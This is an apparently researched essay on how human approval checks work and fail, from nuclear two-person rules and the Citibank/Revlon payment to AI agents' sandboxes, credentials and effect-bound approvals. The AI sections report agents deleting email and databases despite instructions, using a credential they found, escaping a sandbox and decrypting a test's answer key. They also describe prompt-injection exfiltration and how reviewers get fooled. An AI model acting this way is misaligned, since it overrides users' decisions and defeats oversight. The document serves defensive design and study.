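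The rule also obstructs a lone insider. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* reports that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. A second lock stops a thief who has only one key, but an approver who only reads requests gives less protection against a thief than against a slip, because slips happen at random, while a dishonest requester can pick the colleague who reads least carefully and ask at the end of a long shift. The detection rates from the nursing trials therefore probably overstate how often a second person would catch deliberate wrongdoing.

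Two insiders who work together defeat the two-person rule, and the chance of that depends on more than how many people are dishonest. If one employee in a thousand would steal, the chance that two chosen at random both would is one in a million. But thieves don't choose their partners at random. John Walker recruited a colleague, his brother and his son to his spy ring. Two insiders may also turn for the same reason. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* recounts that the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi kept Sikh bodyguards after ordering a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in June 1984, and that two of them killed her that October.

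Protection also depends on how many people are allowed to approve. Three eligible people can form three pairs, while twenty can form 190. A large pool makes it easier to find an approver at night, but it gives a dishonest employee many more possible accomplices.

Robbers can also force two honest people to cooperate. Early on 26 November 1983, six armed men entered a warehouse of the security company Brink's-Mat near Heathrow Airport. Two guards held keys to the vault, and each knew only part of its combination. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over both guards and threatened to kill them until they opened the vault, then left with three tons of gold. Pedersen recounts that another employee, who pretended to be a victim, had given the gang a key to the front door, details of the alarm and the names of the two guards. The split combination had kept him from opening the vault alone, but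 it failed because he could tell the robbers whom to threaten.

The need for two keyholders made the 2004 Northern Bank robbery in Belfast harder. The gang had to seize two households, one of them by posing as police officers, and hold hostages until the bank closed the next day. But threatening the second keyholder took only more of the same planning, so the two keyholders were far from independent safeguards.

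Any number of people can miss the same error if they share a false belief, even when nobody is dishonest or afraid. In 2007 the US Air Force flew cruise missiles with nuclear warheads from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, believing the missiles carried none. Several successive checks should have revealed the mistake, but the people responsible skipped them. A person who skips a check is relying on whoever handled the weapon before, just like an approver who copies someone else's decision. If each of five checks misses 10 percent of errors and people skip each one half the time, independently, about 5 percent of errors still get through. But if one habit leads people to skip all five on the same day, every error that day gets through.

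The mistake was one reason the Air Force's civilian head and its top general lost their jobs in 2008. In 2013 commanders at Minot took 17 missile launch officers off duty for retraining after a poor inspection result. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cold Comfort* (2013) quotes an internal email in which a deputy commander complained of "rot" among the crews, who he said put up with failings to avoid inconvenience. The Secretary of the Air Force replied that this described the attitude of only a few officers, and the inspectors had given the crews a passing grade. Even a few such officers matter, though, because a two-person crew can fail if both members share that attitude. CISAC's *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security* lists Bunn and Sagan's lessons for nuclear managers, one of which is never to assume that people follow the security rules.

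## Where must the check sit so that an AI agent cannot act without it?

Bunn and Sagan advise never assuming that people follow the security rules, and their advice applies to AI agents too. Many users tell an agent to ask before it does anything drastic, then rely on it to obey. Whether the agent can act without asking depends on the software around it and on who holds the passwords.

### How an agent acts

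The language model inside an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request to run a command, delete a file or send a message. A program around the model carries out the request and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this arrangement in Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. The program runs on the user's computer, where it can reach the user's files and network.

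To act on an outside service, such as a bank or a web host, the program also needs a *credential*, typically a string of characters that works like a password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats the agent as another client application. The service checks who is making a request and decides what they may do. But agents often act under their users' identities, so the service cannot distinguish an agent's requests from its user's. The leading protocol for connecting models to tools initially had no authentication in its design.

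The model outputs a request for an action, and either the surrounding program or the outside service carries it out. Designers can put a human check in the instructions the model reads, in the agent's own program, at the edge of a restricted environment, or in a separate service that holds the credential needed for the action.

### An instruction in the prompt

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI assistant called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). OpenClaw began deleting messages in bulk. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Yue used her phone to order it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

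The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens a long conversation so the model can keep working. She believes this removed her instruction, though she had not ruled out that a leftover instruction to be proactive caused the deletions. Either way, OpenClaw could already delete her mail, so her instruction was the only safeguard.

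Seven months earlier, an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies belonging to SaaStr, a community for software founders. Fortune (2025) reports that SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had frozen all changes to the code, and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. SaaStr says it gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But the agent had direct access to the live database during development work because, unknown to SaaStr, the development and live versions shared one database.

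Replit's agent later generated the explanation that it had panicked. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent's access is better established and explains why the error did so much damage.

An instruction fails both parts of the refusal-or-silence test. Yue had approved nothing when the deletions started, and they continued after she refused. Like Marshall's note of August 1945, an instruction changes the rule without removing the ability to break it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) calls a written policy of this kind "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". That is slightly too harsh, because instructions do change what models usually do, and a promise that an agent nearly always keeps is worth having. But the person who gives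 the instruction cannot enforce it.

### A confirmation in the agent's own program

Claude Code has a *Manual mode*, in which the program stops and asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. If the user selects "No", the action does not run. Anthropic explains that the program enforces these permissions, so instructions to the model cannot change what the program allows. In automated runs, where nobody is present to answer, the program denies any action that needs approval unless the user has set up a rule or other software to approve it.

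This arrangement passes the test for every action that triggers the question. Users can choose which actions trigger it by writing rules that forbid an action, require a prompt or allow it freely. The program checks the prohibitions first, so a narrow permission cannot override a broad ban. But rules for commands match the command's text, and differently written commands can start the same program. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

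A confirmation prompt can also appear too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project's files run code on the user's computer before the user had agreed to trust the project. The prompt worked once it appeared, but it did not meet Anderson's requirement that a check always be invoked. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the program wait for the user's answer before processing those files.

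If an action gets past the confirmation prompt, the agent can do nearly anything the user could do from that computer, including deleting personal files and using saved passwords. The user can also turn the prompts off, which Anthropic advises only in an isolated environment where the agent cannot cause damage.

### A sandbox boundary

A *sandbox* is an environment in which the operating system, or a simulated computer called a virtual machine, prevents the agent from reaching files and network addresses outside set limits. The restriction applies to what a command tries to reach, so the command's wording makes no difference.

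OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate layers in Codex, the company's coding agent. The sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, and an approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. In the usual setup, Codex can edit files in the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or to use the network. OpenAI also requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox, where it can contact expected internet addresses but needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

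After Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, the number of permission prompts fell by 84 percent. The actions that no longer trigger a prompt go ahead without a human decision, and the sandbox limits the damage they can do. That may be a good trade, since people pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows. But the refusal-or-silence test now has different results on the two sides of the sandbox's boundary, because only actions that cross it wait for a person. A mistaken agent could still ruin everything in the project folder, which is inside the boundary.

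The boundary must cover both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with open network access could send out sensitive files, while one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox. A sandbox may also cover only some of the agent's tools. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the file-editing tools and connections to outside tools run directly on the user's computer. To confine those too, users have to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

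In February 2026, a participant in an internal security exercise at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting routine-looking instructions into Claude Code. One step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Safeguards that compare an action with the user's wishes could not detect the theft, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped it, such as keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach and blocking the outgoing message.

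Some sandboxes allow no exceptions. Anthropic built the first version of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to run inside a sealed virtual machine because it did not expect typical users to be able to judge technical commands. No component could permit an action outside the machine. This is stricter than a binding authorization, because even a willing person cannot approve a forbidden action. Such a sandbox suits actions that the agent should never take, but not those that somebody may want to permit. Anthropic later moved the part of Cowork that runs the model outside the virtual machine, because a startup failure inside it had made the whole product unusable. Commands that Claude writes still run inside.

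### A separate service that holds the credential

In spring 2026 an AI agent deleted a customer's live database at Railway, a software hosting company. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) reports that the agent used a long-lived account credential it had found on a developer's machine. That credential was all the agent needed, and Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the company's programming interface (API) had always carried out valid requests immediately. Someone deleting the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

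Railway recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to its API. The delay now applies however the request arrives, and it doesn't depend on the agent's instructions or software. But it only gives the customer time to cancel, so the data is still deleted if the customer notices nothing.

An approval is binding only if the agent has no credential that would let it act without that approval. In Anthropic's web version of Claude Code, for example, the agent works in a sandbox with a limited credential that it can use only to contact an intermediary service. When the agent tries to send code to GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, the intermediary checks the request, including whether the code is going to the agreed place. It attaches the real credential and passes the request on only after these checks.

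Software makes that decision, but a designer could have the intermediary wait for a person's approval before it attaches the credential. If the person refused or did nothing, GitHub would receive no valid request. This design comes closest to a permissive action link, because the approver's decision releases a credential the agent lacks.

The protection disappears if the agent can find another copy of the credential. Before 1977, the Strategic Air Command's Minuteman crews already had the code in the launch centre, and Railway's customer was in roughly the same position. OpenAI reduces this risk in the cloud version of Codex by making stored secrets available during environment setup and removing them before the agent starts.

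The agent must also have no access to the person's means of approving. South warns that agents that operate a web browser bypass controls built into APIs. An approval button is therefore not a separate check if the agent can operate the page it is on.

South recommends that services leave decisions about access to a dedicated authorization server, which works best within one organization. Many systems instead let the agent act with the user's own authority. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running scientific computations in which agents act under the scientist's identity and ask for approval before they change anything. The computing centre can trace every action to a person, and the agent can do no more than that person could. But if the approval step failed, the agent could still do everything the scientist is allowed to do.

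| Where the check is | If the person refuses | If the person does nothing | What an agent's error could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The agent can still act | The agent can still act | Everything its access allows |
| Confirmation in the agent's program | No action, provided the program asks | No action, provided the program asks | Nearly everything the user can reach, if an action avoids the prompt |
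| Sandbox boundary | Nothing crosses the boundary | Nothing crosses the boundary | Everything inside, and every service the sandbox may contact |
| Separate service with the only credential | No action | No action | Whatever the agent can do without that credential |

### When another model gives the approval

Most products combine several of these checks. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users limit what the agent can reach, 15 ask for approval during the task, and 14 let users write rules. All 21 involved people in at least one of these ways. The researchers concluded that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe.

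Claude Code has since moved further towards automatic approval. Anthropic now makes *auto mode* the default in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor. In this mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

OpenAI still sends approval requests to the user by default, but it offers a reviewer agent as an alternative and has turned it on in the settings it publishes from its own use. OpenAI argues convincingly that training the main agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome", whereas a separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. If the reviewer runs out of time, the action does not go ahead.

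Both designs block an action unless the reviewing model approves it, so a user who does nothing leaves the decision to software. Anthropic estimates that auto mode catches about 83 percent of the actions in which Claude oversteps what the user wanted, and so misses roughly one in six. The company tells users not to treat auto mode as a replacement for reviewing sensitive operations.

A user can still reserve a decision, even in auto mode, by writing a rule that requires a prompt. Typing "wait until I review before deploying" into the conversation is less reliable. The classifier will normally enforce that request, but Anthropic warns that compaction can remove it, and Yue thinks this happened to hers. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that forbids the action.

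### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The designers of permissive action links had to worry only about people and accidents, because a nuclear weapon doesn't propose its own use or look for a way around its lock. An AI agent both requests the action and is the thing being controlled, and it keeps working towards its goal when something blocks it. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a user's task, and work out which standard test they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key. Anthropic finds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block.

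This makes it harder to know whether a check will last. A company may test a sandbox thoroughly with one model, then put a more capable model inside it a few months later.

Bellovin's lesson from nuclear locks was to find the one path every use must take and block it. But an AI agent can often reach the same result through a command, a script, a web page or another agent. Anthropic's default rules for auto mode list more than forty kinds of action to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk and switching off security tests, and recent versions have added more. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can specify in advance every permission an agent will need, because new subtasks appear as it works. Even a request to delete all temporary files in a folder may be safe in one project and harmful in another.

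Harm can also build up from steps that are each acceptable. Suppose a customer service agent may give refunds of up to $50 without approval. If a fault makes it issue a $50 refund every ten seconds, it will pay out $144,000 in eight hours without breaking the rule. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend layers of limits for this problem, including caps on spending and on the rate of requests. With a cap of $1,000 a day, the faulty agent would stop after 20 refunds, and a person could then decide whether to allow more.

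Caps don't help when the harm comes from a combination of steps. Claude Cowork had to contact Anthropic's own servers to work, so its sandbox allowed that connection. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude use the connection to send a user's documents to an attacker's account. Claude was allowed both to read the documents and to contact the servers, so the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carried the session's own credential. It also began to treat approving an address as permitting everything the agent can do there, not just contact with it.

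### A short list of irreversible actions

The comparison is stronger for actions that only one service can carry out. An agent may have many ways to request a database deletion, but the company that stores the database performs every deletion, so a check there doesn't have to anticipate how the agent will make the request. Railway's original safeguard failed because it covered the website but not the interface that programs use. The company then put the delay on the deletion itself, so it applied however the deletion was requested.

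Designers could therefore reserve binding human approval for a short list of actions, such as destroying backups, making large payments or giving someone control of an account. Huang and Zhou describe a similar scheme that classifies actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. The system blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. Codex already does part of this by requiring approval for destructive actions in connected apps. However, it relies on the app to label an action as destructive, so a missing label could remove the check. A setting that gives Codex full access also removes it.

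Some irreversible harms can happen through more than one service. An agent can leak confidential information in an email, a web form or published code, and nobody can reliably recall it afterwards. Keeping the information away from the agent is safer than looking for a single point at which to ask a person for approval.

The list also has to stay short, because every binding check can block work that should go ahead. Abdelwahab points out that automated deployment scripts relied on Railway's interface acting immediately. If a person had to approve each deletion, a script that cleans up test databases overnight would stop until morning. The 48-hour delay lets the script continue and gives a customer time to reverse a mistake. An action made reversible in this way can come off the list if somebody is likely to notice a mistake before the delay ends.

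For the remaining actions, the service must grant the agent no more authority than the person meant to give. If an administrator approves deleting one test database and the agent receives a credential that can delete any database in the account, the agent can delete the others without further approval.

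## How can an approval be tied to the exact action that follows?

On 11 August 2020, three people approved a payment for Citibank, and the bank sent out almost $900 million that all three believed it was keeping. The money could not leave the bank until all three had agreed, so each decision passed the refusal-or-silence test.

Citibank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, which owed its lenders $7.8 million in interest. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) reports that the interest payment was one step in restructuring $1.8 billion of loans, most of which were not due for another three years. To pay the interest through Flexcube, the bank's loan software, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then redirect the principal to an account inside the bank.

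The federal court that heard the case found that redirecting the principal required entries in three fields, and that the staff had filled in only one. One person entered the payment, another checked it and a manager gave the final approval, and all of them thought one field was enough. Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it gave no amount. The interest was supposed to leave, so the warning didn't look wrong.

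One of the three noticed the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and in 2021 the court ruled that they could. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 2022, two years after the payment. A fourth approver would probably not have helped, since anyone with the same false belief about the fields would have made the same error. A screen showing that almost $900 million was about to go to outside lenders might well have helped, because that was more than a hundred times the intended sum.

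When a person approves an action, the description they read has to match both the action their code or signature covers and the action the executor carries out. At Citibank, Flexcube carried out the instruction exactly as staff had entered it, but they had misunderstood what it would do. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, authorized signers approved a different transaction from the one their screens showed. A mismatch can also arise after a person approves an accurate description, if the request changes before it is executed.

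*Effect binding* ties an approval to the exact action the system will execute, so any change to the action voids the approval. A *trusted display* is a description of the pending action produced by a component the requester does not control. Citibank's warning was a trusted display because it came from the bank's software, not from the employee who entered the payment. But it left out the figure that would have revealed the mistake, so a trusted display also has to state the effect in terms the approver can check.

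### A code that fits only one payment

European banks have had to use a form of effect binding for years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets rules for *strong customer authentication*. Payers confirm a payment with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. This produces an authentication code, which the payment provider may accept only once.

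For remote electronic payments, Article 5 of the regulation also requires *dynamic linking*. The provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering throughout the process.

The regulation leaves the method to the provider. In one approach, the payer's device calculates the code from the amount, the payee and a secret key that the bank also holds. The bank then repeats the calculation for the payment it is about to send. If somebody has changed €50 to €5,000, the bank gets a different code and refuses the payment. An ordinary one-time code shows only that the payer has the phone, so it would also work for the altered payment.

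A thief could still guess the code, so the regulation requires the provider to block further attempts after at most five failures in a row. The later nuclear locks also limited wrong codes.

The link is looser when a payer approves several payments at once, because the code need only be specific to the total amount and the payees. Suppose a company approves a batch that pays €10,000 to one supplier and €90,000 to another. Swapping the two amounts would change neither the total nor the list of payees, so the rule as worded would not require the code to fail. A careful bank could also link the code to each amount.

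Some payments need no code. Providers may skip strong authentication for a remote payment of up to €30, within limits on the number of such payments in a row or their total value. They may also skip it for payments to payees on a list of trusted beneficiaries and for repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee. The payer must authenticate to create the list or start the series. Someone who puts their landlord on the list has therefore approved the recipient of future payments but not the amounts.

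The regulation also addresses payers who use one phone to both order and approve a payment. Malicious software that took over the phone might control both the description and the approval. Providers must reduce this risk, for example by running the two in separate secure environments and checking that nobody has altered the device.

### When the payer approves the fraud

Strong authentication seems to have reduced the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop. According to European Banking Authority and European Central Bank figures summarized in EBA (2025), card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require strong authentication and merchants often do not use it. These payments differ in other ways too, so authentication may not account for the whole gap. The benefit was less clear for credit transfers, in which a payer sends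 money directly from a bank account.

Total payment fraud in the area still rose, from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002 percent of total transaction value. Losses on credit transfers grew by 16 percent to €2.2 billion. Customers bore about 85 percent of those losses, mainly because scammers tricked them into paying. According to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025), in card fraud the thief usually places the order using stolen details, but manipulation of the payer accounts for more than half of credit-transfer fraud by value.

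More recent figures from Ireland show a similar pattern. The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams* reports on a December 2026 review by the Central Bank of Ireland. Scams in which criminals persuade people to send money made up more than 45 percent of Irish payment fraud by value, up from 35 percent in 2024. The losses came to €74.8 million.

Dynamic linking cannot stop a scam that deceives the customer about the reason for a payment, because the code does not cover the reason. Suppose a caller who claims to work for the bank persuades a customer to move their savings to a "safe" account. The customer sees the true amount and account, approves exactly that payment, and the bank carries it out. Authentication could increase scams' share of fraud by reducing other kinds, but this cannot fully explain their growing share, because total fraud has grown too.

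The European Union is responding with new payment rules. Under the agreement described in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, providers must check that a payee's name matches the account identifier and refuse the payment if it does not. This makes the display more useful, because few payers can tell whose account it is from the number. If a scammer poses as the customer's payment provider, the real provider must refund the full loss, as long as the customer has reported the scam to both the police and the provider. The refund rule gives providers a strong reason to stop suspicious payments, though it does not make the approval better informed.

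*Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that EU governments adopted their position on the package by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026. The main measures will apply 18 to 21 months after official publication, according to *Ue* (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor).

### What an approval of an agent's action must cover

A shopper who clicks "buy" on a website approves a specific order. South points out that people instruct AI agents much more loosely, for example by uploading a picture of an invoice with a spoken command. The agent must work out the payee and the amount, and may get either wrong. Someone who approved the instruction has not yet approved the payment the agent derives from it.

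In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) extend dynamic linking to agents. They argue that an approval protects an action only if taking over the agent is not enough to produce the approval and the approval is tied to exactly the action that follows. They divide this requirement into seven properties.

| Property | What it requires | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
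| Independence from the agent | Nothing the agent controls can read, forge, answer or alter the approval | The agent approves its own request |
| Exact binding | The system executes only the action that the person's signature covers | A different action runs under a genuine approval |
| Single use | The approval expires and permits at most one execution | One "yes" pays the same bill twice |
| Trusted display | Trusted software describes the action from its actual contents and labels any comment from the agent as untrusted | The person approves the agent's account of the action |
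| Verifiable record | An outsider can check that the person's device signed for this action | Nobody can settle a later dispute |
| Limited scope | A standing permission covers only matching actions, apart from details the person left open within a stated limit | Permission for a small task covers a larger one |
| Limits on repeated requests | The agent cannot get approval by asking again and again | The person gives in |

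A confirmation can easily fail to be independent of the request it is meant to check. Kodathala and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents under adversarial testing, in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner. Asking twice did not help because the agent asked in the same conversation both times.

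They built a system called Agent Step-Up (ASU) to show how the properties fit together. Suppose an agent tries to pay a printing company €480. It sends the request to a *gateway*, a service on a separate machine that has the power to carry it out. The gateway rewrites the request in a standard form that contains every detail of the payment but leaves out the agent's explanation.

The gateway uses the standard form to calculate a *digest*, a short string that serves as a fingerprint of the request. Changing €480 to €4,800 would produce a completely different digest. The standard form is necessary because putting the same details in a different order would otherwise change the digest too. The gateway also uses this form to write the description, which it shows on the user's phone.

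If the user agrees, the phone uses a secret key to sign the digest together with a number that identifies this one approval. The gateway checks the signature and then executes its stored copy of the request. The agent does not send the request again, so it has no opportunity to substitute another one. Each step takes the gateway a few thousandths of a second, not counting network delays or the time the user takes to read and decide.

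Kodathala and colleagues checked a mathematical model of the design with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds ways to break them. The proof that nothing runs without the person's approval of that exact action depends on three assumptions. The person must decide from the trusted description, not from the agent's comment. Only the holder of the phone may register its key. The page that shows the description must show it accurately, because the phone's key signs the digest without displaying what it stands for. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found a way for the guarantee to fail.

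The phone produces a valid signature for the real action even if its owner relies on the agent's comment. The record therefore proves what the phone signed, but not what the owner believed they were approving.

Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software products that run AI agents and found that none produced an approval record an outsider could verify. They could measure whether approvals were bound to specific actions in eight of the products, and in four of those the action could change after approval. They could test repeated requests in seven, and none of those limited the requests within a single run.

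### Signed mandates for agents that shop

Payment companies have begun to build effect binding into the rules for shopping agents. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the user sees a specific purchase on a trusted display and then signs a record of it, called a *cart mandate*. The signing key is usually kept in secure hardware. The mandate extends dynamic linking beyond the amount and the payee to the contents of the cart.

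The protocol also allows *open mandates*, in which the user signs a set of limits in advance for purchases made when they are absent. Someone might authorize an agent to buy one pair of running shoes in a certain size for no more than $120. The agent cannot buy anything without the signed mandate, but the mandate binds it to the limits and not to a particular pair. Once the user has signed, the purchase goes ahead without further action from them. An open mandate is therefore a form of predelegation, but software can check its conditions, whereas Eisenhower's commanders judged for themselves whether theirs had been met.

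The wording of the limits matters. If the mandate caps each purchase at $120 but does not limit the number of purchases, an agent could buy ten pairs for $1,200 without violating it. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent records what a user authorized as a chain of signed limits, so someone can later trace a purchase back to the user's permission.

Kodathala and colleagues cite a security analysis of Google's protocol, which argued that a valid signature on a mandate does not guarantee that the transaction reflects what the user wanted. If the agent misunderstands a request for trail shoes and fills the cart with road shoes, the user may sign without noticing, and the shop will deliver exactly what the mandate covers. A separate formal analysis of the protocol and three others found inconsistencies in all four.

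### What a trusted display changed

Kodathala and colleagues also measured how much each part of the design helps, using software in place of human approvers. Some approvers were simple programs that imitated a careful, careless or tired person, with error rates the researchers assumed. The others were language models, which some products already use to approve agents' actions.

Binding was the more dependable part. When an approval covered only a session or a run, every change made after it got through, while ASU blocked them all. This follows almost by definition, because the gateway executes only what the person signed for. The result would hold even if the approver were inattentive.

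The trusted display led language models to refuse far more bad requests. Fifteen models from nine companies judged 23 bad requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. The models refused 30 percent of the bad requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98 percent when they saw a description generated from the request itself. Every model improved, and the weakest refused 90 percent.

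The low figure for the agent's description is partly due to the test's design. Some descriptions left out the harmful detail, and in at least one case a bad request and a harmless one had identical descriptions, so no approver could have told them apart. The models did better with the trusted display because it gave them the missing information, not because their judgment improved.

The models also refused 16 percent of harmless requests, compared with none before. They refused most of these because the researchers had put placeholder text where a real message or report would go. Without those refusals, the figure would have been about 2 percent. Suppose that one request in a thousand is bad and that these rates apply to all the others. Out of 100,000 requests, the models would stop 98 of the 100 bad ones, but they would also block about 16,000 sound requests at the higher rate or about 2,000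 at the lower one. The true number would probably be smaller because ordinary requests look less suspicious than the ones in the test, but even the lower rate would be a nuisance.

The simulated approvers' decisions depended heavily on what they read. The researchers replayed 609 combinations of tasks and harmful instructions from AgentDojo, a public test of agent security, with the agent giving a false account of its actions. An approver who compared the description perfectly with the task let through 54 percent of the harmful actions when the agent wrote the description, and 3 percent with the trusted display. An approver who believed the agent's comment whenever it was on the screen still let through 54 percent with the trusted display. Removing the comment cut this to 5 percent, but made almost no difference for the language models.

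A display that showed only the amount and the payee, as dynamic linking requires, also did worse than a full one. A simulated approver who sometimes overlooked details approved 20 percent of harmful actions with the shorter display and 6 percent with the full one, even when the agent described its actions honestly. The amount and payee may be enough for a bank transfer, but an email can do harm through its text or an extra recipient.

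Using a separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted display on the agent's own computer. But none of the experiments included tampering with that display, the main danger a phone guards against. Kodathala and colleagues think a phone is worth using when the computer may be compromised, or when somebody may later have to prove that the approval took place.

A user of ASU can tick a box to allow similar actions, within limits, without further prompts. This standing permission cut the success rate of one kind of harmful request from 20 percent to zero when the approver overlooked some details. But it raised the rate from 30 to 70 percent when the approver said yes to 30 percent of requests without reading them, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

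Limits on repeated requests helped only partly. Without them, an agent that kept asking always got approval from the simulated person, and with them it still succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time. Another simulation tested whether asking less often would help, assuming that each prompt made the next careless approval more likely. Harmful actions succeeded in 62 percent of sessions when the system asked about nothing, 35 percent when it asked about everything, and 31 percent when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Under that last policy, most of the remaining harm came from actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of the policies changed with how quickly people were assumed to tire, and Kodathala and colleagues had no human data from which to estimate this.

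## Do people exercise judgment when they approve AI decisions?

Kodathala and colleagues had to guess how quickly people tire of approving an agent's requests, but Anthropic has published some real figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 percent. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude showed them before it started work.

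OpenAI has published a similar figure, but for an AI reviewer rather than people. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a second AI agent approved 99.1 percent of requests to act outside the sandbox. They also say that fatigue, lack of expertise, or both lead human users to approve commands without fully understanding them.

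### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic takes its 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. That may be true, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer catches 90 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 2 percent of the sound ones. A careless reviewer wrongly refuses the same number of sound requests but catches only 10 percent of the harmful ones.

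| Reviewer (illustrative) | Harmful requests stopped | Sound requests blocked | Share of requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 of 10 | About 200 | 97.9% |
| Careless | 1 of 10 | About 200 | 98.0% |

The two reviewers approve almost the same share of requests, although one stops nine times as many harmful requests as the other. Even the careful reviewer blocks about 22 sound requests for every harmful one. Someone who keeps hearing that their refusals were mistaken may start to refuse less often.

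Careful review also takes time. If 100 requests arrive every hour and each takes two minutes to review, keeping up would take 3.3 reviewers working without a break. A single reviewer would have 36 seconds per request. Reviewing all 10,000 requests in the illustration at two minutes each would take 333 hours, or 37 hours for each of the nine harmful requests stopped.

Designers can reduce the load on human reviewers by asking them about fewer actions. In an example from OpenAI's own use, Trębacz and colleagues describe 10,000 actions, of which 720 reached the edge of the sandbox and would have interrupted a user. At two minutes each, those 720 would take 24 hours to review. An automated reviewer denied seven, and only three ended with the agent stopping to ask a person.

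### Would anyone notice a dangerous command?

Showing people something they should refuse is a better test of whether they are reading. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused.

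Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start. Fatigue explains only some of the approvals, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on.

Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the model missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total blocked only to 943. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the model's, the testers would have caught about 16.

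These testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete a month's work. Anthropic also published the experiment to support its decision to make auto mode the default. But even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would miss 59 percent of them.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

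None of this shows that a classifier is better than a person who reads every request. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said that switching would arguably be a step backwards for someone who checked each action carefully.

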